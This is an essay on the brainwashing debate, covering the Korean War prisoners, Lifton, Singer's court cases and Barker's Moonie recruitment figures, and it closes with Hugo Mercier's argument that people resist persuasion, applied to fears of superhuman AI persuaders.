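# Brainwashing, cult recruitment and the fear of superhuman AI persuasion

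## Thought reform and the claim that cults control minds

Superpersuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do clearly better than the best human persuaders can. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast in October 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it did at general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. People who want to know how far such a power could go often look to cults for a precedent, because cults seem to use only talk and company to get ordinary people to give up career, family and savings for beliefs they would have found absurd a few months earlier. If human recruiters can do that reliably, a better recruiter is an alarming prospect. Psychiatrists, psychologists and sociologists argued for about forty years over whether recruiters can, in a debate that began with prisoners of war.

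### The prisoners of the Korean War

Edward Hunter, an American journalist, introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950. He translated it from the Chinese *xinao*, literally "wash brain", and used it to mean a technique that supposedly replaces a person's beliefs against their will. In *Brainwashing*, a history hostile to the theory, Introvigne identifies Hunter as a CIA agent who used journalism as a cover. On this account, the agency spread the idea as propaganda, then partly believed it and tried to reproduce the technique in its MK-ULTRA project, with inconclusive results.

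The Korean War made the word "brainwashing" famous. Chinese radio broadcast what it presented as US Marine Colonel Frank Schwable's confession to germ warfare. The United Nations commander, Mark Clark, blamed "mind-annihilating methods". Twenty-one American prisoners refused to go home when the fighting ended in 1953.

The full record is much less frightening. The Chinese and North Koreans captured roughly 7,000 Americans. About 2,700 died in captivity and about 4,400 returned. The 21 who refused to return were about one in two hundred of the survivors, and they could have had reasons other than conversion for staying. Some had informed on fellow prisoners and feared a court martial. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, gave racism at home as his reason. Most of the 21 had left China by the mid-1960s.

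More soldiers collaborated than converted, though how many depends on what counts as collaboration. In a study for the Army, the psychologist Julius Segal classed about 15 per cent of the returning soldiers as collaborators and 5 per cent as resisters; the rest had mostly tried to keep out of trouble. A Defense Department review in 1955 found that 192 men could be charged with serious offences. A year later, the Army reported that several government agencies had searched exhaustively and found no conclusively documented case of brainwashing.

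Edgar Schein, a psychologist then working for the Army, interviewed returning prisoners in 1953 and pieced together what the camps had done. The Chinese took away officers and natural leaders, recruited informers so that nobody trusted anybody, and held back mail selectively. They ran daily lectures, followed by group discussion and written self-criticism, and they rewarded men who went along. This got them a good deal of compliance, in the form of petitions, broadcasts and confessions. It got them very few Communists, and Schein judged that for the effort spent the programme had largely failed. (The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has since made this record part of his case that people are hard to fool.)

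Schein then studied American civilians who had been held in Chinese prisons, where the pressure was heavier. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), he used the title phrase to mean changing the beliefs of people who cannot leave.

### Lifton's study of thought reform

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton published the fullest account in the same year, in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. "Thought reform" is his term for the Chinese Communist programme of confession, group pressure and re-education. In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, he interviewed 40 people who had been through it. Twenty-five were Westerners, many of them missionaries and most just out of prison. The other 15 were Chinese people who had fled after indoctrination in universities and similar places. He saw many of them repeatedly, for hours at a time, and took down their life histories. A few years later he sought out some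 of the Westerners again to find out which effects had lasted.

Their stories followed much the same order. Interrogators began by attacking the prisoner's identity, telling him he was a spy and not a doctor or priest. Cellmates, who had to show progress of their own, denounced him for hours in "struggle" sessions. Guards kept him in chains and without sleep. Under this pressure he came to feel a general guilt before he knew what he was guilty of, and he betrayed himself further by denouncing friends and colleagues. Some prisoners came to fear madness or death.

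Then an official would take off the chains, let the man rest, and offer him a way out if he confessed. Early confessions were often wild inventions. Gradually the prisoner learned to retell real events in his life from his captors' point of view, so that ordinary talk with an acquaintance became espionage. Months or years of group study followed. The process ended with a final, polished confession and what Lifton called rebirth, in which the prisoner saw himself and the world through his captors' eyes. The captors used force throughout the first half of this sequence, but in the second half the prisoner did much of the work himself, and later writers on cults focused on this second half.

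Lifton drew eight themes from his interviews to describe what he called totalism, meaning an environment that lays claim to the whole of a person. The most basic is milieu control, which is control over everything a person hears, reads and says, including their inner dialogue. Ordinary censorship handles the outer part, but controlling inner dialogue takes longer. If every cellmate reports what you say and counts your silence as a sign of bad thoughts, you can't try out a doubt on anyone, and after a while you stop raising it even with yourself. People normally check what they hear against other sources and their own reflection. Milieu control removes both checks, so they can judge a thought only by whether it agrees with the group.

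Lifton compared milieu control with the two-way telescreen in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thought the Chinese controlled people more deeply than Orwell's machine did, because they used other people to do the watching. He also thought that milieu control was never complete. News leaks in, and people who get out can start checking what they are told again.

The other seven themes describe what goes on inside the closed space. Leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous and providential ("mystical manipulation"). They keep everyone guilty by setting a standard of purity that nobody can meet, and they exploit that guilt by making confession a continual duty. The group treats its doctrine as a "sacred science", both holy and exact. It uses stock phrases to close off hard questions, a practice Lifton called "loading the language". Members must accept the doctrine over their own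 memories when the two conflict ("doctrine over person"). Finally, the group claims the right to decide who may exist ("dispensing of existence").

Lifton judged the programme a failure at winning Westerners to a Communist view of the world. A few of them sounded like converts on release, and more were badly confused. By the time of the follow-up, most had moved back towards their old views or against Communism, though some still felt fear and guilt. It is harder to draw conclusions from the 15 Chinese subjects, since all of them had fled and so were hardly typical. Lifton believed that thought reform had worked better on those who stayed in China, which fits the rest of his account, in which the new beliefs held up best where the milieu continued.

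### Singer's case against the cults

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, had studied returned prisoners at the Walter Reed Army Medical Center in the 1950s. Two decades later she was seeing former members of new religious movements, the term most sociologists prefer to "cults". Her 1979 article *Coming Out of the Cults* drew on work with about 300 of them and described depression, indecision, lapses into trance-like states, and fear of the group they had left. Many had been healthy students from ordinary families. She concluded that the groups had done something to them that resembled what Lifton and Schein had described.

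In its mature form, her theory has six conditions, none of which requires physical confinement. The group keeps recruits unaware that it has a plan to change them. It controls their time and surroundings, and it makes them feel powerless and dependent. It uses rewards and punishments both to discourage the habits of their old life and to instil the new doctrine. It also maintains a closed system of logic that treats any criticism as evidence of a fault in the critic.

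Singer thought that the absence of force could make the process stronger. A prisoner of war knows he is a prisoner, so he can sign what the camp commander gives him and keep his own opinion, as most of the men in Korea did. A recruit who thinks he has found friends has no such reason to hold back, and he cannot refuse a process that nobody has told him about. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe added in 1986 that the older programmes had mainly attacked peripheral parts of the self, such as political opinions, while the newer ones attacked central parts, such as emotional stability and sense of worth. If that is right, the failure in Korea is only weak evidence against Singer's view, because the camps used a cruder method.

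The story of David Molko, whom she examined, shows what she had in mind. *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), a decision of the Supreme Court of California, recounts the facts as Molko gave them. He was 27, a new law graduate unsure of his future, when two strangers at a San Francisco bus stop invited him to dinner in January 1979. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no, although they belonged to the Unification Church of Sun Myung Moon. That same night he rode in a van to a farm at Boonville, hours to the north. Members went with him even to the bathroom, and exercise, lectures and discussion filled each day. When he asked to go home, they told him that a bus left at three in the morning and urged him to stay. On the twelfth day he learned who his hosts were and was angry, but he stayed. He later became a formal member and gave the church $6,000.

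Singer's evidence is weak because of where it came from. By her own count in 1979, about three-quarters of the people in her discussion groups had left cults through legal conservatorships, in which a court gave parents control over an adult child. Their families had removed them, and others had often since told them that they were victims of mind control. She had no comparable group of contented members or of people who had left on their own.

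### What the psychologists and the courts decided

In 1983, the American Psychological Association's (APA) Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility set up a planning committee, which was followed by a task force chaired by Singer. In *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) argued that groups can lead people into harmful decisions that they believe they are making freely. They also conceded that there were no reliable data for comparing harm in cults with harm in mainstream society, and suggested an in-depth study of ten to fifteen randomly chosen groups. A larger problem was that they defined a cult as a group that uses unethically manipulative techniques, to the actual or possible detriment of members or others, which made the claim that cults manipulate people true by definition.

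In February 1987, while the task force was still at work, the American Psychological Association (1987) and 23 scholars, among them the sociologist Eileen Barker, filed a brief in Molko's lawsuit against the church. They quoted Singer's declaration that under systematic manipulation "the recruit, in fact, loses the capacity to exercise his own free will", and replied that this was not a meaningful scientific concept. The association moved to withdraw its name in March, but the scholars stayed on the brief. Bigg (1989), one of the association's legal officers, wrote in the memorandum *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* that the reason was procedural, as the directors thought it premature to take a position before the task force had reported.

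The board answered Singer on 11 May 1987, in the American Psychological Association's memorandum *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987). It was "unable to accept" the report, which it found lacking in scientific rigour and even-handedness. One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" explained nothing and that psychologists did not know much about techniques of persuasion. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, called some of the reasoning almost ridiculous, but thought the task force had an extremely difficult job in an area without good data. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

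So the board rejected the report but declined to rule on the theory. People on both sides have blurred this distinction. The *Motion to Exclude Testimony of Margaret Singer* (1991) argued in court that the association had rejected her thesis itself because it lacked a scientific basis. Singer and Ofshe, who sued the association and lost, described the decision in similar terms in their court papers. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, from the International Cultic Studies Association, which is critical of cults, objects with some justification that scholars quote the memorandum selectively and present it as the profession's final judgment.

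The Supreme Court of California decided Molko's case in October 1988. He and another former member, Tracy Leal, had sued the church after deprogrammers hired by their parents seized them in the street and persuaded them to leave it. Lower courts had thrown the suit out. The justices ruled 6 to 1 that it could go to trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. They allowed the claims for fraud and emotional distress, and Molko's claim for his $6,000, but rejected the claim of false imprisonment. The court expressly declined to decide whether brainwashing exists. It reasoned that because experts disagreed, whether Molko and Leal had been brainwashed was a question of fact for a jury. The parties settled before a jury decided it.

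Singer fared worse in *United States v. Fishman* (1990), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, pleaded insanity and partly blamed the influence of the Church of Scientology. The judge allowed Singer to testify about Fishman's state of mind, but not to base her opinion on thought reform, and he excluded Ofshe's testimony altogether. He applied the *Frye* test, which requires a scientific theory to be generally accepted in its field before an expert may rely on it in court. The two sides had submitted about equal numbers of declarations from reputable scholars. At best, he wrote, the evidence showed that the experts "disagree as to whether or not there is agreement". He therefore excluded the theory, but did not find it false.

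Both courts said Lifton and Schein had found brainwashing "remarkably effective". This is a strange summary, since each man had reported how little conversion lasted or took hold.

### From captives to people free to leave

Singer's whole case depends on applying a theory about prisoners to people who were free to leave. Her critics thought the theory did not apply without captivity. The judge in *Fishman* borrowed an illustration from one of the briefs, in which a mugger with a knife gets money from nearly everyone, while a harmless beggar gets it only from some people. Singer was claiming, in effect, that the beggar could overcome a person's will as the mugger does. Leal admitted that she had been free to leave and that no one had threatened her with force. She said she stayed because she believed her family would be damned if she left. The dissenting judge in her case, published as *Leal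 v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, objected that the harm she and Molko complained of came from indoctrination without force, not from the initial lie.

Singer's side had a fair answer based on the texts. Schein had written that his model covered anyone "constrained by physical, social or psychological forces from leaving", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that neither he nor Lifton made physical force essential. But the judge pointed out that the same continuum includes college fraternities, the armed forces and Alcoholics Anonymous. A concept that broad can describe strong influence, but it can't by itself show that anyone lost the power to choose. Neither side could easily claim Lifton, who wrote in 1987 that cults were "not primarily a psychiatric problem" and contributed the foreword to Singer's book in 1995.

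Deception and mind control are separate claims. The deception is well supported, and the church conceded it for the purposes of the argument. Recruiters who lie about who they are can get people to a farm they would never otherwise have agreed to visit, and the ordinary law of fraud can deal with that. Singer's theory has to explain why Molko stayed after he learned the truth. She argues that by then he could not have decided otherwise. The evidence is chiefly that he stayed and later regretted it, but we would expect the same of a lonely young man who had been persuaded and then changed his mind. He was also capable of studying for the California bar examination and sitting it while living in the church's house. Three days with the deprogrammers then reversed his conversion. Perhaps the new beliefs had never gone deep, or perhaps pressure in a closed room works in either direction.

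Introvigne objects that the theory is circular, since its proponents conclude that a group brainwashes because they think no one would otherwise believe such things. The objection is fair against the looser versions and the task force's definition, but less fair against Singer's six conditions, which an observer could look for without any opinion about the doctrine. Her theory can be tested, but not with evidence from former patients. The prisoner record cannot test it either, because she holds that friendship works where captivity failed. Testing it requires counting everyone who went through the same lectures and affection, including those who went home, and Barker made that count.

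## Barker's study of Moonie recruitment and the dispute over what it shows

Barker came to the subject when the Unification Church invited her to speak at a London conference with several Nobel laureates. It was the early 1970s, and she was studying how eminent scientists used science to argue for or against religious beliefs. She recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that when she and her husband learned who the hosts were, he said she couldn't go, and she replied that nothing could stop her now. Later a young church member, a Cambridge history graduate, complained to her that another sociologist was about to give a paper on the church based only on the press and one disaffected former member. She answered that the sociologist had little choice, since the church did not open itself to researchers. The member asked whether she would do a study if it did.

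Barker and the church took about two years to agree on terms. She insisted on independent funding, which came from Britain's Social Science Research Council. She also insisted on a complete list of British members, so that she could pick interviewees at random and not rely on people the church put forward. The church feared that deprogrammers might get the list, so it gave her dates of birth and joining but incomplete names.

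Barker spent nearly seven years on the work. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists Barker's questionnaire samples as 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them. Barker also questioned former members, parents, and a comparison group of people from similar backgrounds with no connection to the church. The guests who attended a workshop and then went home matter most for the argument over Singer's theory, because Singer's evidence included nobody like them.

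### Counting the recruits

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who went to a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. The first workshop normally lasted a weekend. Anyone who wanted more could go on to a seven-day workshop and then a twelve-day one before becoming a member. Writers who cite the study give different figures, mostly because they count different things, but the figures are fairly consistent when put in order.

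| Stage reached | Share of workshop guests |
|---|---|
| Went on to a second workshop | about 33% |
| Agreed to join | about 10% |
| Joined for more than a week | 8% |
| Full-time members after one year | 5% |
| Members after two years | under 4% |

The figures for a week and for two years come from Barker's 1989 handbook, *New Religious Movements: A Practical Introduction*, as quoted in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of sources by the essayist Gwern. The one-year figure is from the economist Laurence Iannaccone, whom Gwern also quotes. Some writers give 5 per cent as the two-year figure, probably by mistake. Barker wrote that 90 per cent of guests resisted the pressure to become members. Others say that 90 per cent had no further involvement, which can't be right if a third of the guests went to a second workshop.

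The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 guests at similar workshops in the United States at around the same time. Seventy-four did not stay beyond the first two days, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers.

These rates explain why the church was so much smaller than people thought. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, many indignant listeners contacted the station. One of them, the chairman of the anti-cult group FAIR, said he knew of hundreds who had joined. He and Barker could both have been right, because turnover was so high that hundreds of people could join without the total ever rising much.

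### Where to start counting

The rate is far lower if the count starts earlier. Barker wrote in the 1989 handbook that of everyone who had visited one of the movement's centres in 1979, at least 999 in every 1,000 had resisted its persuasion by the mid-1980s. The fall from nearly 4 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 has two causes. Most visitors never went to a workshop, so the starting group is much larger. The lower figure also gives members several more years in which to leave. (Iannaccone, who stops the clock at two years, says that fewer than one visitor in 200 remained.)

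A casual visitor's chance of becoming a Moonie was close to zero. A recruiter able to talk to hundreds of millions of people, as an AI could, would still gain a lot of converts at that rate. But the rate for visitors provides little evidence about Singer's theory, because someone who dropped in for an hour had not been through the process she described. The workshop guests had been through at least some of it.

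Even the workshop figure combines people with different amounts of exposure, since two-thirds of the guests left after the first weekend. If nearly all the joiners had been to a second workshop, then about one in four of the people who attended a second workshop joined for more than a week. That rate is much higher, but the least interested guests had already gone home. The church's hold on people who did join should be measured separately, by counting how many joiners stayed, and fewer than half stayed for two years.

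Defenders of the mind-control theory have replied that even 4 per cent is remarkable. Only about 1 per cent of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies answered his call to come forward, and they went home to their jobs and families, whereas the Moonie recruits who stayed became full-time missionaries. This is a fair point about how good the recruiters were, but it isn't much evidence of a special technique, because they had whole days with people who had already agreed to give up a weekend.

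### Why some guests joined and most did not

Barker's main argument rests on how differently guests responded to similar treatment. They heard much the same lectures and spent their days with the same attentive hosts, yet most went home. If this treatment could override a person's judgement, most should have joined. Who joined must therefore have depended partly on the guests themselves. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, concluded that mind control could hardly be an adequate explanation of membership.

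The low rate of joining is a strong argument against a technique that is supposed to work on nearly anyone. It is a weaker argument against the claim that the workshop overpowered a susceptible few, since a drug that cures only one patient in twelve may still have caused that patient's recovery. Defenders of the theory say they never claimed more than this. But ordinary persuasion also works on some people and not on others, so they still need a reason to think the workshop did something different.

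*The Making of a Moonie*, Barker's 1984 book on the study, has chapters on control of the environment, deception, "love-bombing" (the church's lavish affection towards guests) and suggestibility. According to Iannaccone's summary, she found no sign that the church confined recruits, drugged them or kept them from sleeping, and she judged the food "no worse than that in most college residences". A 1984 review of the book in The Spectator described the typical member in the West as a middle-class man in his twenties. Converts did not seem especially weak or disturbed, since psychologists who compared them with the general population found little difference.

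Barker thought a match between what people wanted and what the church offered distinguished those who joined. In *The Unification Church* (2018), she writes that it gave young people something they "felt, or could be easily led to feel, was lacking in their lives". This varied from person to person, but she thinks outsiders overlooked the appeal of the theology, in which all of history is God's attempt to restore what Adam and Eve had lost. By writing "could be easily led to feel", she concedes a good deal to her critics, because a recruiter who creates a sense of lack and then offers to fill it is doing more than meeting a demand. Barker had doubted from the start that either total control or a completely free choice could fully explain why people joined.

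Recruitment in London may also have been milder than in California. The camp at Boonville, where Molko went, had a reputation for more systematic and effective recruiting, and Galanter reported that recruiters around San Francisco generally hid who they were. Barker stayed at a Californian camp, but her count is from London. Still, full-time membership in the United States never passed a few thousand, which would be odd if the Californian recruiters had found a method that most people couldn't resist.

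### Zablocki and the cost of leaving

In a long defence of brainwashing theory, published in two parts in 1997 and 1998, the American sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that it explains why committed members find it hard to leave, not why people join. He therefore thought recruitment figures were the wrong evidence for judging it. He pointed to exit costs, meaning the material, social or emotional losses a member would face by leaving. Some groups shun people who leave, keep their property and children, or make veiled threats.

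Janja Lalich, a sociologist who had spent years in a political cult, also separates brainwashing from recruitment. Kent and Lindquist, in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, quote her view that brainwashing is a slow process that groups do not typically use when they first approach people. If she is right, the fact that 92 per cent of guests did not join after a workshop is only weak evidence against brainwashing.

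Zablocki also gave up the idea that brainwashing destroys free will. He wrote that brainwashed people are unfree only in the sense that social and cultural constraints make everyone unfree. His version is therefore easier to defend than Singer's, but it is less clear what the word "brainwashing" adds. A mother who will lose her children if she leaves a commune has a good reason to stay, and she may fully understand her position. A case supports Zablocki only if leaving is hard because the group has changed what the member believes. Leal is a better example than the mother because she stayed out of a belief that her family would be damned if she left.

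The figures on leaving are a bigger problem for Zablocki than the figures on joining. Most of the joiners Barker studied chose to leave within two years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the church had made leaving unbearable. Barker adds that a large majority of the first cohort of children born into the movement have also left, though they had known its teaching all their lives. David Bromley, another sociologist who had studied the Moonies, replied to Zablocki that such groups generally lose their recruits within months. He also asked how groups with such different origins and leaders could all have discovered the same psychological technique at almost the same time.

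Zablocki could answer that people who left early had never become fully committed, and that his theory is about those who stayed. This is partly reasonable, since we can learn little about a member of fifteen years from two years of departures. But if everyone who leaves is counted as not having been brainwashed, no rate of departure could count against the theory. He would need a way to identify brainwashed members before seeing who leaves. Researchers could also test the theory by comparing many groups to see whether believers leave less often where leaving is emotionally harder, after allowing for money and children. Zablocki admitted that he couldn't prove his theory empirically, and asked only that his colleagues not dismiss it out of hand.

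### When the effect is rare but extreme

A low average can hide a very strong effect on a few people. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them from cyanide poisoning. Many had no real choice, including nearly 300 who were under 17 and several adults who were shot as they tried to escape. Others lined up and drank the poison. Low conversion rates elsewhere don't explain how Jones brought them to that point, and a group can do terrible harm with only a few people this devoted.

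Barker accepts that influence can be this extreme. After interviewing a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed as a suicide bomber, she concluded that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to "an almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Kent and Lindquist quote this conclusion and think it more or less settles whether brainwashing can restrict free will. One prisoner's case is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but Barker's conclusion does mean that her 1979 figures can't be used to show that extreme influence is impossible, since she doesn't believe that herself.

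A group can also end up with a few devoted members because less willing recruits leave at each stage. Those who remain will be unusually committed even if the group has changed nobody very much. Some critics of cults now describe mind control partly as a series of steps that selects the most willing people and then indoctrinates them. Gwern doubts that cults filter people on purpose, since they work so hard to recruit more, and remarks that a gym which loses 99 per cent of its New Year members need not be screening them for loyalty. But the filtering would work whether or not anyone intended it. Recruitment figures alone can't separate filtering from indoctrination. Researchers would need to measure people's beliefs and attachments before they joined.

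### Who paid the researchers

Zablocki also wrote that a significant amount of cult money had gone to scholars, for research, publications and conferences. He named nobody, but the journalist Charlotte Allen reported that Barker and Bromley were among five prominent scholars who had attended conferences subsidised by such groups. In 1983, the journal *Sociological Analysis* had already published a special issue on whether scholars should go to the Unification Church's conferences. Barker defended going, while James Beckford, who also rejected the brainwashing theory, argued against it.

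Money and personal history may have biased people on both sides. Expert witnesses and deprogrammers earned large fees from the claim that cults control minds. Kent and Lindquist point out that Dick Anthony, a leading critic of the theory, was a devotee of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba, while two of its defenders, Lalich and Alexandra Stein, had each belonged to a political cult. Barker admitted in 1995 that researchers became less inclined to publish unflattering facts about these movements when they felt people were saying bad things about them that were untrue.

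That admission is a good reason not to rely on sociologists' silence about abuse inside the groups, but a much weaker reason to doubt Barker's count. A public research council funded her study, Galanter got similar results, and critics of cults use her figures in their own arguments. The church did supply the membership list, but it disliked admitting that people were leaving, so it had more reason to inflate its numbers than to shrink them. Singer's side has the worse sampling problem. Barker cites repeated findings that people who left voluntarily describe their old groups much less harshly than those who were deprogrammed.

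### The argument in 2026

Most sociologists of religion still reject brainwashing as an explanation of conversion, while a minority, including Kent and Lalich, think the concept is sound. They disagree partly because they use the word for different things. Kent and Lindquist distinguish the programme a group runs from the state of mind it is meant to produce, and a group can run the programme without producing that state of mind. If the word means the programme, the Chinese camps practised brainwashing, although it mostly failed.

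The brainwashing theory has returned to court through laws against human trafficking. Religion Watch's *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion* (2026) relays an account by Introvigne and Marco Respinti, who campaign against these cases and so are not neutral. They write that Argentina's special prosecutors for trafficking formed ties with anti-cult activists and began to treat volunteer work in religious communities as forced labour obtained through psychological coercion. The targets included two Christian groups, Cómo vivir por Fe and Iglesia Tabernáculo Internacional. Courts rejected those accusations, but other cases are pending, and Opus Dei has also been accused of slave labour. Introvigne and Respinti see a similar trend in the United States, and they have issued a manifesto against it with other scholars and religious-freedom activists.

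According to Introvigne, the authorities took members' denials that they were victims as evidence of manipulation. If so, the Argentine theory has the same flaw as the loosest versions of Zablocki's, since no statement by a member could count against it. Courts can punish threats and unpaid labour without deciding whether anyone's mind was controlled.

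## Mercier's case that people are hard to fool, and its use against AI fears

Hugo Mercier, who works at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, has a general theory that would explain why Barker found so few recruits in the one church she studied. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are rather good at deciding whom to trust and what to believe, and usually err by rejecting something true, so preachers, politicians and advertisers seldom change many minds. He explained the theory at length and applied it to AI in a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity.

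### Why communication needs a filter

The theory starts from an evolutionary argument that Mercier credits to Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication between animals lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. Otherwise senders would evolve to stop sending or receivers to stop listening, much as cave animals lose their sight. Humans rely on what others tell them far more than any other ape does, so listening must have benefited them, which it could have done only if they could tell useful messages from harmful ones.

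Even enemies can communicate if the signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs do better to chase another one. A mother and her foetus share far more interests, but the foetus has no reliable way to show how much food it needs. Each releases large amounts of hormones to counter the other's, and the foetus gets about as much food as it would have anyway.

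Mercier thinks humans began suspicious and slowly became more open, though many people imagine that we began gullible and slowly learned suspicion. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is. If our ancestors were similarly wary, they could safely become more open only as they got better at checking what others told them. This is why Mercier calls the checking mechanisms "open vigilance".

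The evolutionary premise supports less than it may seem to. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the thread *I'm interviewing the author of Not Born Yesterday*, pointed out that it gives a reason to doubt that people accept harmful beliefs, but not that they accept false ones. Some people can also be badly harmed even if people benefit on average, and ways of judging claims that worked in small bands of hunter-gatherers may work badly now. Mercier grants that the modern environment is strange, but thinks it mostly makes people too stubborn. He says that people who refuse vaccines have all heard the accurate account somewhere and rejected it. This is true, but people who reject the accurate account have often accepted a false one instead.

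### How people check what they hear

Mercier calls the most basic mechanism plausibility checking. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, so someone told there is an elephant in his garden will doubt it before he thinks about the speaker's motives. By itself, this check would stop people from learning anything surprising, but Mercier describes two ways past it.

Sound arguments can change people's minds. When experimenters give people a logic puzzle that most get wrong, and then show them a sound argument for the right answer, they accept it fairly easily, even if they had been sure of their own. Trust also matters, and it depends on whether the speaker is likely to know and whether he has a reason to mislead. Even a brother you trust with your life has a reason to mislead you when he advises you to fold at poker. People also somewhat favor their own opinions. If they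 guess the length of the Nile and then hear a stranger's guess, they move about a third of the way towards it on average. They are more willing to move if the stranger can explain that he has studied Egypt.

If a surprising claim comes with neither a good argument nor a trusted source, people mostly keep the view they had. Advertisers and propagandists usually offer neither, since they have little time to argue and their motive is obvious.

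The theory fits the Korean War well, because the prisoners had good reason to distrust their captors. It answers Singer much less well, since the recruits she described thought they had found friends. Molko made the kind of check Mercier would expect when he asked his hosts about religion, but they lied. Such vigilance depends on the evidence a listener has, so a recruiter who controls that evidence can get past it for a while. The theory is better at explaining why so few guests stayed after hearing the lectures.

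Mercier also names a systematic weakness, which is that people often fail to notice when several friends who agree all got the idea from the same place, and so count one opinion many times. This could matter a good deal for AI. If your colleagues and your sister have all consulted the same model, you may mistake its answer for the independent judgement of people you trust.

### Tired listeners, brainwashing and subliminal advertising

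Mercier thinks the research is evidence against the common view that people accept claims by default and need effort to reject them. If that view were right, exhaustion and distraction should make people easier to persuade. Mercier thinks that people who are too tired to judge an argument instead stop changing their minds. This makes sense if people normally reject surprising claims and need effort to accept one.

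He blames the common view for two American myths of the mid-twentieth century. One is subliminal advertising, whose promoters said that words flashed too fast to notice during a film would make the audience drink more Coca-Cola. Mercier says that the original claims were invented and that no evidence shows the technique works. The other is brainwashing, which he describes as starving and beating prisoners, keeping them awake, and then making them read Mao for hours.

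In the interview, he recalled that "I think two of them" went over to China, that they had converted only to stop the beatings and the hunger, and that they went back to the United States as soon as they could. The true number was 21, and some were still in China more than ten years later. The men could have gone home after the war, so a wish to stop the beatings can't explain why they stayed. These errors hardly weaken his main point, since 21 is still a tiny share of the survivors.

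But the prisoners are a poor test of the effect of exhaustion, because they were exhausted and also distrusted the people lecturing them. Either could explain why they didn't convert. A proper test would compare rested and exhausted people listening to someone they trusted.

### Beliefs that people act on and beliefs that they don't

To explain why people who are hard to fool still believe so many odd things, Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony, and people act on them without further thought. If your wife tells you she is at home, you behave as though you had seen her there. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but these have little effect on what they do. An official who has seen his boss shredding documents is frightened and keeps quiet, whereas someone who believes that the CIA organised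 the attacks of 11 September 2001 will happily say so at a conference, apparently without expecting the CIA to react as such an organisation would.

People are less vigilant about beliefs that do them no harm, and Mercier thinks this is sensible. Such beliefs may even win them friends or standing. He applies the same idea to religious converts, who he says usually join because they like the people or the activities, or because their friends have already joined, and adopt the doctrine later. If so, showing members how absurd the doctrine is won't do much to get them out, and anyone who wants them to leave should offer the status and companionship they get from the group.

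This explains a good deal about the Moonies. Their recruits met attentive hosts before they were taught theology, and a young man who gives up a career for a community may be getting what he wants. Mercier can also explain some of the sacrifices recruits made. He borrows the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's idea that a recruit who says outrageous things proves his loyalty by showing the group that nobody else will have him. Cutting off one's parents, or handing over savings as Molko did, might prove loyalty in the same way. Barker would object that Mercier leaves out the appeal of the theology.

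Members who seem to act on the doctrine are harder cases. Mercier uses hell as an example of a belief that people hold without acting on it. He argues that if Christians believed in hell as they believe in the desk in front of them, they would never risk eternity for a small sin. Yet Leal said she stayed because she feared her family would be damned. She was suing the church, so we should treat her account with some care, but many members of strict groups describe similar fears. Her belief was reflective by Mercier's test, because nobody perceives damnation, but it still seems to have governed her life.

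Jonestown is even harder for Mercier to explain. Fear or the presence of others may explain why many of those who lined up drank the poison, but they could not have gained friends or standing by dying. Mercier could reply that he calls reflective beliefs only *largely* divorced from behaviour, but he would then need to explain when they do affect it. One possibility is that people accept a doctrine when it requires little of them and they have no strong reason to examine it, and the group demands more later. If so, the weak vigilance that Mercier thinks harmless gets some members into serious trouble.

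### What Mercier said about AI

Wiblin asked Mercier about several versions of the fear, and his overall answer was "I don't think we should worry." Mercier thinks the bottleneck is attention. The internet already has far more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so another thousand would make no difference. A propagandist can hire someone to write an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars, but getting people to read it costs much more. Mercier conceded that cheaper writing might help propagandists slightly more than respectable newspapers.

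Mercier argued that even if an AI wrote a more persuasive book than any human could, few people would read it, and most of those would already have strong views. He added that honest journalists could use the same tools. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) had estimated that people see so little misinformation that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall. Mercier also argues that people believe a photograph because a newspaper with a reputation to lose has vouched for it, and that convincing fakes don't change this. He agreed with Wiblin that if trusted sources did disappear, people would stop changing their minds rather than start believing everything.

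Mercier conceded most about personalised messages. He said the philosopher Peter Singer would be "way more persuasive" if he could talk to each of his readers, because he could then answer the objections his books don't cover. He also cited an experiment in which canvassers talked to people at home about transgender rights for 20 minutes and had a small but detectable effect on their attitudes. Mercier thought many such conversations could add up to large changes in public opinion, but found it hard to see how anyone could scale them up. He said people lack the time and like to read things they can discuss with others.

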